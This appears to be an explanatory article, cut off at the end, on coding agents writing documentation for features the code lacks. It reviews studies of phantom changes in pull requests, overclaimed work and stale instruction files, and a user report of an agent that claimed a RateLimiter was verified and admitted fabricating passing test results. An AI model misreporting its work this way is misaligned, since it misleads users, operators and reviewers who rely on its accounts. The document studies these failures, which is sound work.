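# Aspirational documentation by AI coding agents: documents that describe features the code does not have

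## What aspirational documentation is

Aspirational documentation is text that describes a planned or imagined software feature as if it already existed. People wrote it long before AI did, and AI coding agents now sometimes write it too. These agents are language models that carry out much of a programming task by themselves, editing both the code and the text about it. The next reader, who may be another agent, cannot tell from the description alone that the feature does not exist.

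Take an invented example. A small web service has a README, the introductory file that most software projects keep in their top folder, and the README contains this line:

> Requests are limited to 100 per minute, set by RATE_LIMIT.

RATE_LIMIT is an environment variable, a named value that the person running the service sets outside the program and that the program can read. This service's code never reads it or counts requests, so the service answers every request it receives. An operator who sets RATE_LIMIT to 20 gets no error message, because a program ignores environment variables that its code doesn't read. The sentence is therefore false, but the operator sees no obvious sign of that until heavy traffic arrives.

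### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into a coding agent by building a program around it, called a harness, that gives the model tools, files, instructions and checks. The tools let the model read and edit files, run commands and submit changes.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then produces either a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for one user request.

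Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". It ends the turn because it is a message and not a tool request. The basic loop doesn't compare the message with the files on disk. The agent can check its own work, and Anthropic's guide to its agent, *How Claude Code works*, lists verifying results as one of three phases, after gathering context and taking action. But the model determines what each step requires. The usual check is to run the tests, which exercise code and seldom test what a README says.

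A model's context window limits how much text it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. When a long session approaches this limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. A new session starts without the conversation history, so anything the last session learned can reach it only through the code or other files.

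An agent that doesn't remember earlier sessions relies on written text more than a programmer who worked on the project last week. For long projects, Anthropic has described a setup in which one agent breaks a product specification into a task list, and another builds the features one at a time and leaves written files to carry context across sessions. If one of those files lists rate limiting as finished, the agent starts the next session assuming that it is.

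### What agents write

The false sentence could also appear outside the README. Agents write comments in the code, and changelogs that list what changed between versions. They write instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read to learn about a project and how to work in it. They also keep working notes, such as plans and progress logs, for themselves or for later sessions.

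Much of what agents do with documentation involves these last two kinds, which are meant for agents. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent looked for, read or wrote documentation. Instruction files and working notes accounted for 60.5% of these occasions, and API references, the listings of functions that programmers consult, accounted for 1.3%.

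When an agent finishes a piece of work, it often opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a written description, which someone reviews before merging it into the project. Suppose the description in the example is "Adds rate limiting" but the only file changed is the README. This is a phantom change, meaning a change that appears in the pull request's description but not in its code. If the agent also reports to its user that it built the limiter and tested it thoroughly, it is overclaiming, which means reporting more work, or more thorough work, than it did. One missing feature can lead to aspirational documentation, a phantom change and overclaiming. The user reads the agent's closing report once, but the README stays in the project until somebody edits it.

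### Never true, out of date, or planned

A mismatch between a document and the code can come about in more than one way, and the remedy depends on which.

The rate-limit sentence is a never-true claim, a statement about the software that was false when its author wrote it. A stale claim was true when written but became false when the code changed. The same sentence would be stale if the service had a limiter in the spring, the README described it correctly, and a programmer removed the limiter in the summer without updating the README. Readers in the autumn would see the same sentence and the same code in either case. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) gives a small example of staleness in which an agent records that the function parse_url returns a tuple (a plain ordered group of values), and then someone changes the function to return a dataclass (an object with named fields). Agents do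 act on outdated text, and *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that they used an old test command in 78 of 80 runs.

A project's history can show whether a false claim in its documentation is stale or was never true, which its current state cannot show. Programmers record their changes as commits, dated steps that anyone can replay. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) used the commits of open-source projects to separate claims in their instruction files that were wrong from the start from claims that later changes had made false. It checked statements about where files and folders are, and rules about which part of the code may use which other part. A stale claim matches some earlier version of the code. No earlier version matches the claim about the rate limiter in the original example, so a programmer who looks for the commit that broke it will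 not find one.

Aspirational documentation describes something that nobody has built, so not every claim that was never true is aspirational. If parse_url had returned a dataclass all along, the agent's note would be a mistake about existing code. The definition depends only on the text and the code, so documentation can be aspirational even if nobody meant to deceive or planned to build the feature.

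Documentation of a real plan is not aspirational in this sense if it labels the plan as one. For example, "Planned: limit requests to 100 per minute, set by RATE_LIMIT" is true as long as somebody does plan to add the limit. *Implementation Status*, a page from one software project, applies such labels to a whole system. The project's main design paper describes a target system, much of which does not exist yet, so the page lists the status of 78 capabilities: 17 deployed, 7 partial, 32 planned, 9 deferred and 13 rejected. Someone who read only the design paper might easily mistake the planned capabilities for deployed ones.

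The "partial" rows show that a feature can be only partly built. One row in the list covers a mechanism that saves what agents have learned. The mechanism exists, but it does not work because the agents never write the section it looks for. The rate limiter could end up in the same state if the code read RATE_LIMIT and logged the number but refused no requests. The code would then support half of the README's sentence, but not the half that matters to the operator.

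### The same sentence as a specification

A specification is a document that states what the software is required to do, whether or not it does so yet. The rate-limit sentence would be fine in a file called "Requirements for version 2". Its wording could stay the same, since specifications often use the present tense for things that do not exist. The difference is whether the text or the code has to change when the two disagree.

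A specification works like the shopper's list, and a description like the detective's, in an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both have butter on them and the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and changing his list would not correct it. The detective's mistake is in his list.

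Software engineers have long made the same distinction. Jackson (1995), in *Software Requirements & Specifications*, used two terms from grammar, the indicative for stating facts and the optative for expressing wishes. He advised against relying on English verbs to mark the difference, and wanted facts and wishes in separate descriptions. A university course slide, *Principle of Uniform Mood*, presents this as a rule for specification documents, on the ground that mixing the two confuses writers as well as readers. Jackson also wanted them separate because a description's status changes during a project. A wish becomes a fact once the finished software is running, so the rate-limit sentence changes from a requirement to an accurate description without anyone editing it. Problems arise if people read it as a description before then, or if the rate limit is never built.

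Whether a README line misleads depends on who reads it as much as on how it is labelled. A programmer assigned to build the limiter can safely read the line as a work order, but an operator deciding whether to put the service on the public internet takes it to mean that the protection already exists. A coding agent in a new session has only the file, without the assignment or the conversation behind it. *State Current Behavior, Not Aspiration*, a documentation rule on a personal website, calls unlabelled intentions "false contracts" and lists what may follow: someone builds against a feature that doesn't exist, reports a bug that isn't one, or keeps preserving a guarantee the code never provided.

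Some sentences are hard to classify. Ghimire and Damian's examples include rules such as never importing server code into the client, the part of a program that runs on the user's side. If the existing code already does this, it breaks the rule, but the rule is not exactly false, because a rule can forbid something that is still happening. An agent that infers from the rule that the client contains no server code is still wrong. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has.

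### Writing the README first

Programmers sometimes write the description before the code on purpose. Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of the code-hosting site GitHub, argued for this in an August 2010 essay called *Readme Driven Development*. Willison (2010) linked to it that month and highlighted its central claim, that you do not know what you will be coding until you have written about your software. In a piece of the same title, seanmonstar (2010) quotes Preston-Werner comparing the experience to a programmer's first automated tests, because both catch errors that would otherwise have slipped into the code. Reitz (2013), who wrote Requests, a Python library for fetching things over the web, reports in *How I Develop Things and Why* that he works the same way, filling the README with usage examples before he writes any code.

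*Documentation Driven Development* (2017) describes the method. The programmer first writes a README with a name, a one-sentence description and example code for software that does not exist yet. The programmer next copies the examples into a test file and then writes the code, correcting the README wherever an example turns out to be a bad idea. Later changes follow the same order, starting with the README.

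So the README is false for a while, which is acceptable because its author knows it is false and the tests made from its examples fail until the features are built. An aspirational README by an agent can look identical, but it may have no failing test, and there may be no one who remembers that the feature is missing. The rate-limit sentence would need its own test, one that sends 101 requests within a minute and checks for a refusal. The blog post *README-driven Development* recommends publishing the README early, probably with a big warning that the software is just an idea so far, so that other people can start building the features.

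Companies have also announced software well before it existed, often enough that the industry has a word for it, vaporware. Customers have nothing to run in that case, whereas an aspirational sentence in a README accompanies a working program and appears among mostly true sentences, which make it more believable.

### Two ways to close the gap

Suppose someone now notices that nothing in the service reads RATE_LIMIT. There are two ways to make the README and the code agree.

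A document-side fix changes the text but not the code. The editor might delete the sentence, mark it as planned, or replace it with a plain statement that the service does not limit requests. Deletion keeps the document from misleading new readers, but the plain statement is more useful because an operator who reads it will know to put some other protection in front of the service.

A code-side fix changes the code so that it does what the text claims. Here the programmer has to make the service read RATE_LIMIT, default to 100 if the operator has not set it, count requests over each minute and refuse the excess. The programmer also has to decide what the sentence leaves open, such as whether the limit applies to each client or to all of them together. This is much more work than deleting a line. Code that reads the variable but does nothing with it would satisfy anyone who only searched the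 code for the name.

If an operator has set RATE_LIMIT to 20 and opened the service to the public, the document-side fix leaves the service as exposed as before. The operator will not find out without rereading the README or hearing about the change some other way. The code-side fix protects the service once the operator installs the new version, but it may disrupt a client who has been sending 300 requests a minute without trouble.

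The right fix depends on whether the project's owner asked for the limit. If the owner did and the agent produced only the sentence, deleting the sentence is wrong, like the shopper writing "margarine" on his list. If the agent made the limit up, deleting the sentence is the right fix, because building the limiter would add behaviour that nobody wanted. Either fix makes the README and the code agree, so a reviewer who checks only for agreement will accept either one, even if the owner asked for a rate limit and still does not have it.

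## How often agents describe work that the code does not contain

Nobody has measured how often an agent writes a sentence like the one about RATE_LIMIT in a README. Researchers have counted related mismatches, mostly in pull requests, because GitHub stores each description next to the code changes. In the largest of these counts, 1.7% of agents' pull requests had a clear mismatch. That figure comes from a rough automatic score, and many of the mismatched descriptions may be plans for work that the agent never finished.

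### Descriptions of pull requests

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests with their code changes. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public collection of work by five coding agents. The study included only closed pull requests for six common types of task, from projects with permissive licences and more than 100 GitHub stars. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) used the same collection and reports that it covers 24 December 2024 to 4 August 2025, so the figures describe agents from more than a year ago.

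Reading 23,247 pull requests by hand would take too long, so Gong and colleagues gave each one a similarity score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed. File type measures whether the changed files include the kinds that the description mentions, such as tests. Task type measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. A description that lists new tests is plainly wrong if no test file changed.

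Gong and colleagues flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61. A pull request with no match on file type can score at most 0.6, so it is always flagged. One that fails completely on either scope or task type but is otherwise perfect scores 0.7 and is not flagged. None of the three parts of the score depends on what the code does. Suppose an agent submits "Adds rate limiting" with a change that reads RATE_LIMIT and logs the number but refuses no requests. The score could still be high, because the right kinds of file have changed and the description may be the right length.

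To set the threshold and test the score, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and labelled each description as aligned with the code, partly aligned or misaligned. Against these labels the score had a precision of 0.742, so about three in four of the flagged pull requests were misaligned. Its recall was 0.548, so it flagged just over half of the misaligned ones. The published ratios fit a sample with 42 misaligned pull requests, where the score correctly flagged 23 and wrongly flagged 8 others, so both figures rest on a few dozen cases.

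In the whole collection, the score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. If precision and recall were the same there as in the sample, about 301 of the 406 would be correctly flagged and the true total would be about 550, or 2.4%. This correction is rough because the researchers picked the 600 sampled pull requests to cover every agent, task type and range of scores, so the mix differs from the full collection. They also warn that their way of setting the threshold weakens any claim about absolute rates. They counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned for this purpose.

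The rates differ widely between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Share flagged | Accepted, if flagged | Accepted, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
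| All | 23,247 | 406 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot, GitHub's own agent, wrote 12% of the pull requests and 58% of the flagged ones. Codex wrote 72% of all the pull requests, so the overall rate depends heavily on how Codex behaved in that period. The Claude Code rate is based on two cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 3.3%. The type of task mattered less than the agent. Chores (routine upkeep) had the highest rate at 4.0%, compared with 1.5% for new features and 1.0% each for documentation and tests.

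A low score indicates that something is probably wrong with a description but doesn't identify the fault. Gong and colleagues therefore read another 374 flagged pull requests in addition to the first 600. Of the 974 in total, 432 had partly or wholly misaligned descriptions. Among these, 45.4% described changes that the code did not contain ("phantom changes"), 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had generic or unfinished text.

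The 45.4% is a share of the 432 faulty descriptions, which comes to about 196 phantom changes, or 0.8% of all 23,247 pull requests. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers did not read the other 22,273 pull requests. The score misses nearly half of the clear mismatches, so it will have missed some phantom changes too.

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, accepted 28.3% of the pull requests that the score flagged and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, for which maintainers accepted only 8 of 234 flagged pull requests. For the other four agents together, the study's figures work out to 62% acceptance for flagged pull requests and 83% for the rest. Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance for flagged pull requests after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the study cannot establish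 whether the descriptions were the reason, because an agent that describes its work badly may also have done it badly.

The flagged pull requests that maintainers accepted took longer to merge, 55.8 hours on average against 16.0. The 112 of these 115 pull requests included in the study's breakdown by agent averaged about 34 hours, so a few very slow merges seem to account for much of the difference.

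### Plans for unfinished work

Copilot's numbers are probably due to the order in which it works. According to GitHub, the agent plans the work, opens a pull request, and then writes and tests the code. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) supports this. In 99% of the Copilot pull requests in its data that contained tests, the commits present at the opening had not changed any files, so any changes the description claimed at that point had not yet been made.

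GitHub also says that Copilot updates the description as it works, so the description can match the code by the time the agent finishes. But agents sometimes stop halfway, and then the plan may stay in the description. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejected bug fixes to problems on the provider's side, a category that includes pull requests with no commits at all. In one case, Copilot had used up its allowance of model requests.

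Gong and colleagues seem to have encountered such cases. They advise reviewers to check that the diff, the list of changed lines, is not empty, and to look for markers such as [WIP] (work in progress) or [Failed] and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Phantom changes also made up 74.0% of the faulty Copilot descriptions, far above the overall share. Given this and the 3.4% acceptance rate, many phantom changes are probably plans left over from abandoned pull requests. The study gives no count of these, so they cannot be subtracted from the total.

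A leftover plan on a rejected pull request never enters the project, so an operator who reads the README will not see it. The 115 flagged pull requests that maintainers accepted, 0.5% of the total, therefore give a better idea of how often badly described changes enter the project. That number still includes false alarms and descriptions that claimed too little, and it leaves out everything the score missed.

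People may make the same mistakes in their own pull requests. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, again from AIDev. They measured how closely each description resembled its code changes, using two counts of shared words and two models that turn text and code into lists of numbers for comparison. The agents' descriptions were slightly closer to the code on all four measures. On one model, the averages were 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people.

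This is weak evidence that agents describe their work as honestly as people do. The comparison covers only merged pull requests with code changes, which excludes the abandoned plans. A description can also resemble the code without being true. The worst agent description still scored 0.72 on that model, and a description of a rate limiter will resemble code that mentions rate limits even if the code never refuses a request. Gong and colleagues tried another model of this kind in place of their score. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only about one in twelve of its flags was right in the labelled sample.

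### Paths and rules in instruction files

A false claim in an instruction file can mislead agents many times because they load the file at the start of every session, whereas a pull request's description matters mainly during review. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 claims in the instruction files of open-source projects that a particular file or folder exists, such as src/server/routes/. They replayed project histories to separate claims that had become outdated from those that were never true.

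Their program could not find 5.3% of these paths, or 12.2% of the 1,857 paths in READMEs from the same projects. Both figures overstate the error rate, because the program also picked up text that was never a claim about the project, such as placeholder names or, especially in READMEs, paths on the user's own machine. Ghimire and Damian labelled 300 of the missing paths by hand. Only 42% of those from instruction files and 29% of those from READMEs were real errors, which lowers the estimated error rates to 2.2% and 3.5%. They regard the two kinds of document as about equally accurate.

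The same correction changes the balance between never-true and stale claims. Of the 2,182 paths missing from instruction files, 1,737 had never existed while the claim was in the file. The other 445 existed when someone wrote the claim and disappeared later. Without correction, 80% of the missing paths would look never-true. But only 31% of the sampled paths in the never-existed group were real errors, compared with 30 of the 32 sampled stale ones. That makes sense, since a path that once existed in the project was certainly a real path, while placeholders and misread text end up in the never-existed group. Applying these shares gives:

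- Never true: 1,737 × 0.31 ≈ 538 real errors
- Stale: 445 × 30/32 ≈ 417 real errors

Of about 955 claims in total, 538 (56%) were never true and 417 (44%) went stale. The 31% comes from only about 148 sampled paths, so the never-true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 62%. Over the whole period 1,151 claims went stale, and someone had corrected or removed 706 of them by the end, which left the 445. A count of every claim that was ever wrong would therefore include more stale claims.

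The accuracy of a file path does not establish whether a feature exists. If a file says that the rate limiter is in src/ratelimit/ but the code is in src/limits/, the service still limits requests. If src/ratelimit/ exists but contains only an empty file, the path is right but there is no limiter. In 27 of the 76 real errors that Ghimire and Damian labelled in instruction files, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the project, which suggests a move or a rename. Some of the never-true errors, namely folders from a planned layout that nobody built and files that "seem invented", do fit the definition of aspirational documentation. Ghimire and Damian do not count these separately.

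The second kind of claim that Ghimire and Damian studied, rules about which part of the code may use which other part, is closer to aspirational text. They could check 184 such rules and confirmed that the existing code broke 33 of them, or 18%, on the day they were written. One rule banned a library for interface components because the team was removing it, but the code still imported that library 132 times. Another rule, which included no such explanation, banned a standard data-format package from business code that used it 107 times. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, which fits the view that such rules describe the architecture a team wants.

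Agents may have written few of these files. About 25% had a trace of an agent in the commit that first added them, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. In those files, 4.9% of paths were missing, against 5.5% in the rest, before correcting for false alarms. Of the 33 broken rules, 24 came from commits with no agent trace. But agents do not always leave a trace, and a trace on the first commit does not identify who wrote a particular sentence or edited the file later. There is no sign in the data that agents make more of these errors than people do, but the data are too coarse to rule it out.

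### Missing updates and older comments

Agents also make the opposite mistake, changing code without updating its documentation. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn examined 29,669 agent pull requests that changed at least one code file and found that 63.2% changed no documentation file. The share ranged from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin. It was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.

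Some of the 63.2% of pull requests may not have left any document wrong, because refactoring often needs no change to a README and the study counts comments inside code files as code. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also had no comparable data on people, so they do not claim that agents are worse. They did find that gaps tend to last. When an agent changed a code file without touching the documentation, a later pull request changed that file and some documentation together within 90 days in 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the first change had included documentation.

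For false feature claims, the study mainly shows the limits of simple measures. A pull request that adds the RATE_LIMIT sentence to the README and changes one unrelated code file would count as having updated its documentation. Merged pull requests that changed both code and documentation took a median of 40 seconds from opening to merging, so if anyone compared the README with the code, they must usually have done so before the pull request opened. However, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 214 of 475 merged agent pull requests were changed between submission and merging, and some of those changes made READMEs, other documentation and comments match the agents' code.

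Mismatches between documentation and code were common before coding agents arrived, and code comments give some idea of the rate. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) examined 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects, along with the comments explaining what each function does. They used a language model to flag possible contradictions and checked the flagged pairs by hand. In 211 pairs, or 11%, either the comment or the code was wrong. That is a lower bound because they did not check the pairs the model didn't flag.

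These 211 pairs contained 352 mismatches, and about 30% were features that the comment described but the code lacked. One example comes from pandas, a widely used Python library for data analysis. According to the comment on its set_test_mode function, the function stores an extra "True" each time a certain calculation succeeds. The function only switches a mode on or off and empties a list. The comment was compared only with this function, so another function in the library might do the storing.

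Xu and colleagues call the pairs "developer-written", but the study describes no check for AI authorship. People probably wrote most of the comments, since all 20 projects had at least two years of history, but some of the functions may be recent work by agents. The gap between the 11% and the 1.7% for pull requests doesn't show that agents are more careful, because a comment may have had years to become outdated, whereas a pull request's description is about code written at nearly the same time. Xu and colleagues also looked for any contradiction within a single function, a much finer test than whether a description mentions the right kinds of file. The 11% does mean that an agent trained on public code, or reading an established project, will meet plenty of comments that are already wrong.

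### Reports from developers

Some developers have described whole projects with this problem. These anecdotes show what such a project can look like, but not how common such projects are.

brodo, in *People putting AI-generated fake projects on GitHub*, a post on the forum Hacker News, describes looking for a library that implements QUIC, a protocol for sending data over the internet. One candidate had a README that called it "PRODUCTION READY" and promised very high performance. The same author had published a database, a scripting language, a compression library and more. Having looked into the code, brodo judged all of it to be AI-made and non-working, but the post includes no failed test or other evidence of either. A commenter asked what would change if a person had written the library by hand and still called it production-ready. That is a fair question, since the README would be just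 as false.

The second report, Flamehaven's *I Audited 10 Open-Source Bio-AI Repos*, describes a collection of instructions and code for medical AI agents as it stood in March 2026. One document in the collection offers a workflow that generates candidate drug molecules, but the function behind it only edits the string of letters that represents a molecule, without doing any chemistry. Given ethanol, written as CCO, it returns C(C)CO once and CCOF twice. A researcher or agent reading only the workflow document would miss the comment in the code explaining that the function mocks a generative model and that a real application would call one.

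Another project in the same audit resembles the invented web service example. It has rate limiting, but according to Flamehaven the limit can disappear in the default mode, so an operator who sees the feature in the code could still run the service without it. Flamehaven was promoting a scoring system for such projects, which is a reason to treat the audit's overall verdicts with some care. It is also unclear from the audit whether people or agents wrote the documents.

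### The missing count

No published study appears to have counted false feature claims in READMEs that agents are known to have written. Such a count requires reliably identifying who wrote each sentence and checking the sentence against the code. The pull request studies have authorship information, since AIDev records which agent opened each pull request. The study of code comments made a similar comparison between text and code, but only for single functions whose authors are mostly unknown.

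Combining the two would take more than running the existing measures on READMEs. Suppose an agent opens a pull request called "Documents rate limiting" that only adds the RATE_LIMIT sentence to the README. Gong and colleagues would find no mismatch because the description matches the change, and De Michele and Tantithamthavorn left out pull requests that change no code. The README is still false, but someone would discover that only by sending the service 101 requests in a minute or reading the code that handles them.

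## How a document comes to describe code that was not written

An agent could write the false RATE_LIMIT sentence in at least six ways. It might restate a plan as a fact, list a feature because similar READMEs usually do, or rely on the name of an unfinished function. It might also describe a file that was never saved to disk, or cut its work short as its context window fills up. Training that rewards work for looking complete is a sixth possible cause, and it could make the other five more likely.

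The evidence for these explanations is uneven. People have seen agents leave functions unfinished, stop early and report files that did not exist. It is still a hypothesis that typical READMEs and training rewards contribute to false documentation.

### Compilers and tests check code but rarely prose

An agent that invents something in code usually gets an error. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) lists the typical ones: a "module not found" error for importing a library that does not exist, an attribute or import error for calling a function that a real library lacks, and a type error for passing the wrong kind of data. The harness adds the error to the prompt, so the agent can correct its mistake. A false sentence in a README produces no error, because it does not affect how the service runs.

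Compilers and tests can also miss a feature that was never written, because a compiler checks only the code it receives and tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. If a project has no limiter and no test for one, the missing limiter causes no compile error or test failure.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, give some idea of how often an error would expose an invention. They sent 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, such as using a package that does not exist, and 91 similar requests that were possible. A language model then sorted the 2,542 responses that contained something invented. In 47% of them, the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist, so it would fail. In another 43%, the code used only real packages and would run, but a comment, a name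 or the explanation was false.

*How to audit an iOS app that Cursor or Claude built*, an article by a developer who sells such audits, describes the same problem in finished apps. According to the article, agents write documentation and code together, but "only one of them gets compiled". In its main example, the README or CLAUDE.md describes a migration plan, a set of steps for converting users' stored data when the app's data format changes. The code has none and relies on the automatic conversion in Apple's framework. This works until a change is too complicated for the framework, and then the app either cannot open its data or silently loses some of it. The article does not report how many of the audited apps had this fault.

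Passing tests don't prove much about a feature either. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared 660 runnable test suites, written by a language model and three coding agents, against reference tests. Most of the agents' errors, 67% in Java and 82% in Python, were in mock assertions. These are the lines that check whether the code used a stand-in component correctly. Missing assertions alone made up more than 44% of the errors. In the web service, a test that sends one request and checks for a reply will pass with or without a limiter.

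### A plan becomes a description

Suppose a user asks an agent to build the web service and includes the requirement "Limit requests to 100 per minute, set by RATE_LIMIT". The agent copies this into a plan as one of eight tasks, builds the main functions and then writes the README. The requirement is still in the agent's context, and the wording needs little change to serve as documentation.

Evidence that the limiter is missing is harder to find, because that evidence is an absence of code. The agent would have to search the project for RATE_LIMIT and notice that only the plan mentions it. If it writes "Requests are limited to 100 per minute" without searching, it has only reworded the requirement as a description of the code.

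Task lists make this mistake even easier, since an agent can mark a task as done by changing one character. Glama's *Verify Task Completions*, an entry in a directory of tools for agents, describes a program that looks for "phantom completions", which are tasks marked as done in a plan although no code for them exists. The tool's maker evidently expected the problem, but the entry includes no estimate of how common it is. A README based on a task list with these errors would repeat them.

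The clearest observed case is the plans that Copilot left in its pull request descriptions, though these are not READMEs. Neither those plans nor the unbuilt folders in Ghimire and Damian's instruction files isolate the effect of having a plan in the context. An experiment could isolate it by giving agents the same unfinished service with and without the plan, then counting how many features each README describes that the code lacks.

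### Filling in a typical README

An agent might also invent a rate limiter that nobody has mentioned. Suppose a user gives it the code of a small web service and asks for a README. Language models learn from public text that includes many READMEs with a list of features and a table of settings. The model may add RATE_LIMIT to such a table, after PORT and LOG_LEVEL, only because it would look natural there.

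Dasu and colleagues come close to testing this. In one request, they asked for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip, much like a real package's README. Of the 17 models, 16 responded to the request as if the package existed.

The wording of a request also affected how often models invented answers. They did so for 64% of requests that began "For our internal docs", compared with 44% for "Quick question" and 43% for "I'm learning". But the rate was almost as high, at 63%, for requests about modernising a service. Dasu and colleagues think the rate depends on whether the task sounds like something already approved. Only 23 requests had the documentation wording, and the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and that of the two kinds of question runs from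 8 to 34 percentage points.

These models had no files to check, unlike an agent writing a README for an existing project. The user had also already named the package, so the models were accepting a false premise more than adding a feature of their own.

Agents that can read the code seem to invent whole features less often. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on updating the documentation of real open-source projects. Only 6.1% of 1,267 submissions contained fabricated content such as invented classes, flags or endpoints, while 36.6% misdescribed something, usually a real feature. In 33.1%, the agent had not read the relevant code and made a plausible assumption instead.

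For example, one agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on server clusters, uses a new update method by default. It does for new installations, but installations made with version 3 keep the old method unless the user switches. Two of the study's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents. The study also excluded documentation written from scratch, where habits learned from other READMEs would have the most opportunity to appear.

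Some README generators have a built-in template. In *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation*, Saleh, Tesfay and colleagues (2026) collected the section headings of existing READMEs and used them to guide the text their systems wrote for 180 projects. In the multi-agent version, a reviewer agent compared each section with the code and sent back inaccurate ones. To limit cost, the system accepted a section after three failed reviews. They acknowledge that this may sometimes let poor text through.

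### A stub with the feature's name

A stub is code that has the right name and inputs but does not do the work. Programmers write stubs so that they can get the rest of a program running first. In the web service, an agent might write this one and move on:

```python
class RateLimiter:
    """Limits requests to RATE_LIMIT per minute."""

    def allow(self, client):
        return True  # TODO: count requests
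```

The service calls allow() for each request, always gets True and responds to the request. The code runs without errors. When the agent later writes the README, its context contains a class called RateLimiter and a one-line description that already includes nearly every word of the false sentence.

Agents do leave stubs in the code they write. *RealBench* (2026), a test of how well models write whole projects from a system design, reports that the code often has unfinished core modules or placeholders that do nothing. When Anthropic had Claude build a music production app, a second agent tested it and found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. *verify phase*, a set of instructions for an agent that checks other agents' work, warns that the task "create chat component" can be marked complete when the component is a placeholder.

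The published library *api_claude 0.4.0* has both the stub and the misleading description. Its rate limiter statistics include a function called current_throughput, which is documented as "Calculate current throughput". The function always returns 0.0, and a comment inside it describes it as a placeholder. The library is written in Rust, whose documentation tool publishes the description but not the comment. It is unclear whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

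A careful reader could avoid the mistake by relying on the code instead of the name, but language models don't always do so. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in short pieces of code without changing what the code did. They asked models to choose between the correct description and the description of an unrelated piece of code. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with either the original names or neutral ones such as func0. With names taken from the unrelated code, its accuracy fell to 76%. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 93% to 52%, about what guessing would give.

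Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Misleading names made little difference in a separate task, where nearby code was enough to determine a variable's data type. An agent that opens the RateLimiter stub should therefore have a good chance of noticing that it always returns True. The risk is greater when the agent works from names alone, as one part of Saleh and colleagues' system did when it chose which files the writing agents could use.

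### Files that never reached the disk

An agent cannot see the disk directly. Its context contains its request to write a file and the result the harness returns. If the write fails but the harness reports success, or the model ignores the error, the conversation still contains the full text of a file that does not exist. Documentation based on the conversation may describe that file correctly, including its function names.

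In May 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reported another case involving a rate limiter. According to *Antigravity bug* (2026), the program displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then reported that it had verified and exported a component called RateLimiter, and it wrote a walkthrough that included output from passing tests. The user searched the disk and the project's history and found that neither new file existed and no commit had ever contained a RateLimiter.

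The report is inconsistent about whether any of the seven changes reached the disk. It first states that none did, but later quotes the agent as saying that the user had found part of one there. Some of the agent's work may have survived, but the limiter was missing either way.

When the user asked what had happened, the agent replied that its changes had been in a temporary area when it ran the tests, and that it had made up the passing results. This explanation is not good evidence of the cause, because the model gave it after seeing the user's findings and could not observe how the harness had handled its requests. A faulty tool may have returned false success messages, or the model may have invented output for commands that failed or never ran. A log of the tool calls could show which happened, but the user does not list one among the evidence.

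This is one user's account, so it shows at most that such a failure can happen. The same user described two other false reports within five days. In one, the agent claimed to have written six items, but three were stubs with empty properties. The seven files in the later case included LAST-SESSION-STATE.md, apparently a note for the next session. The note would be false if it was saved to disk and the code was not.

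### Running out of context

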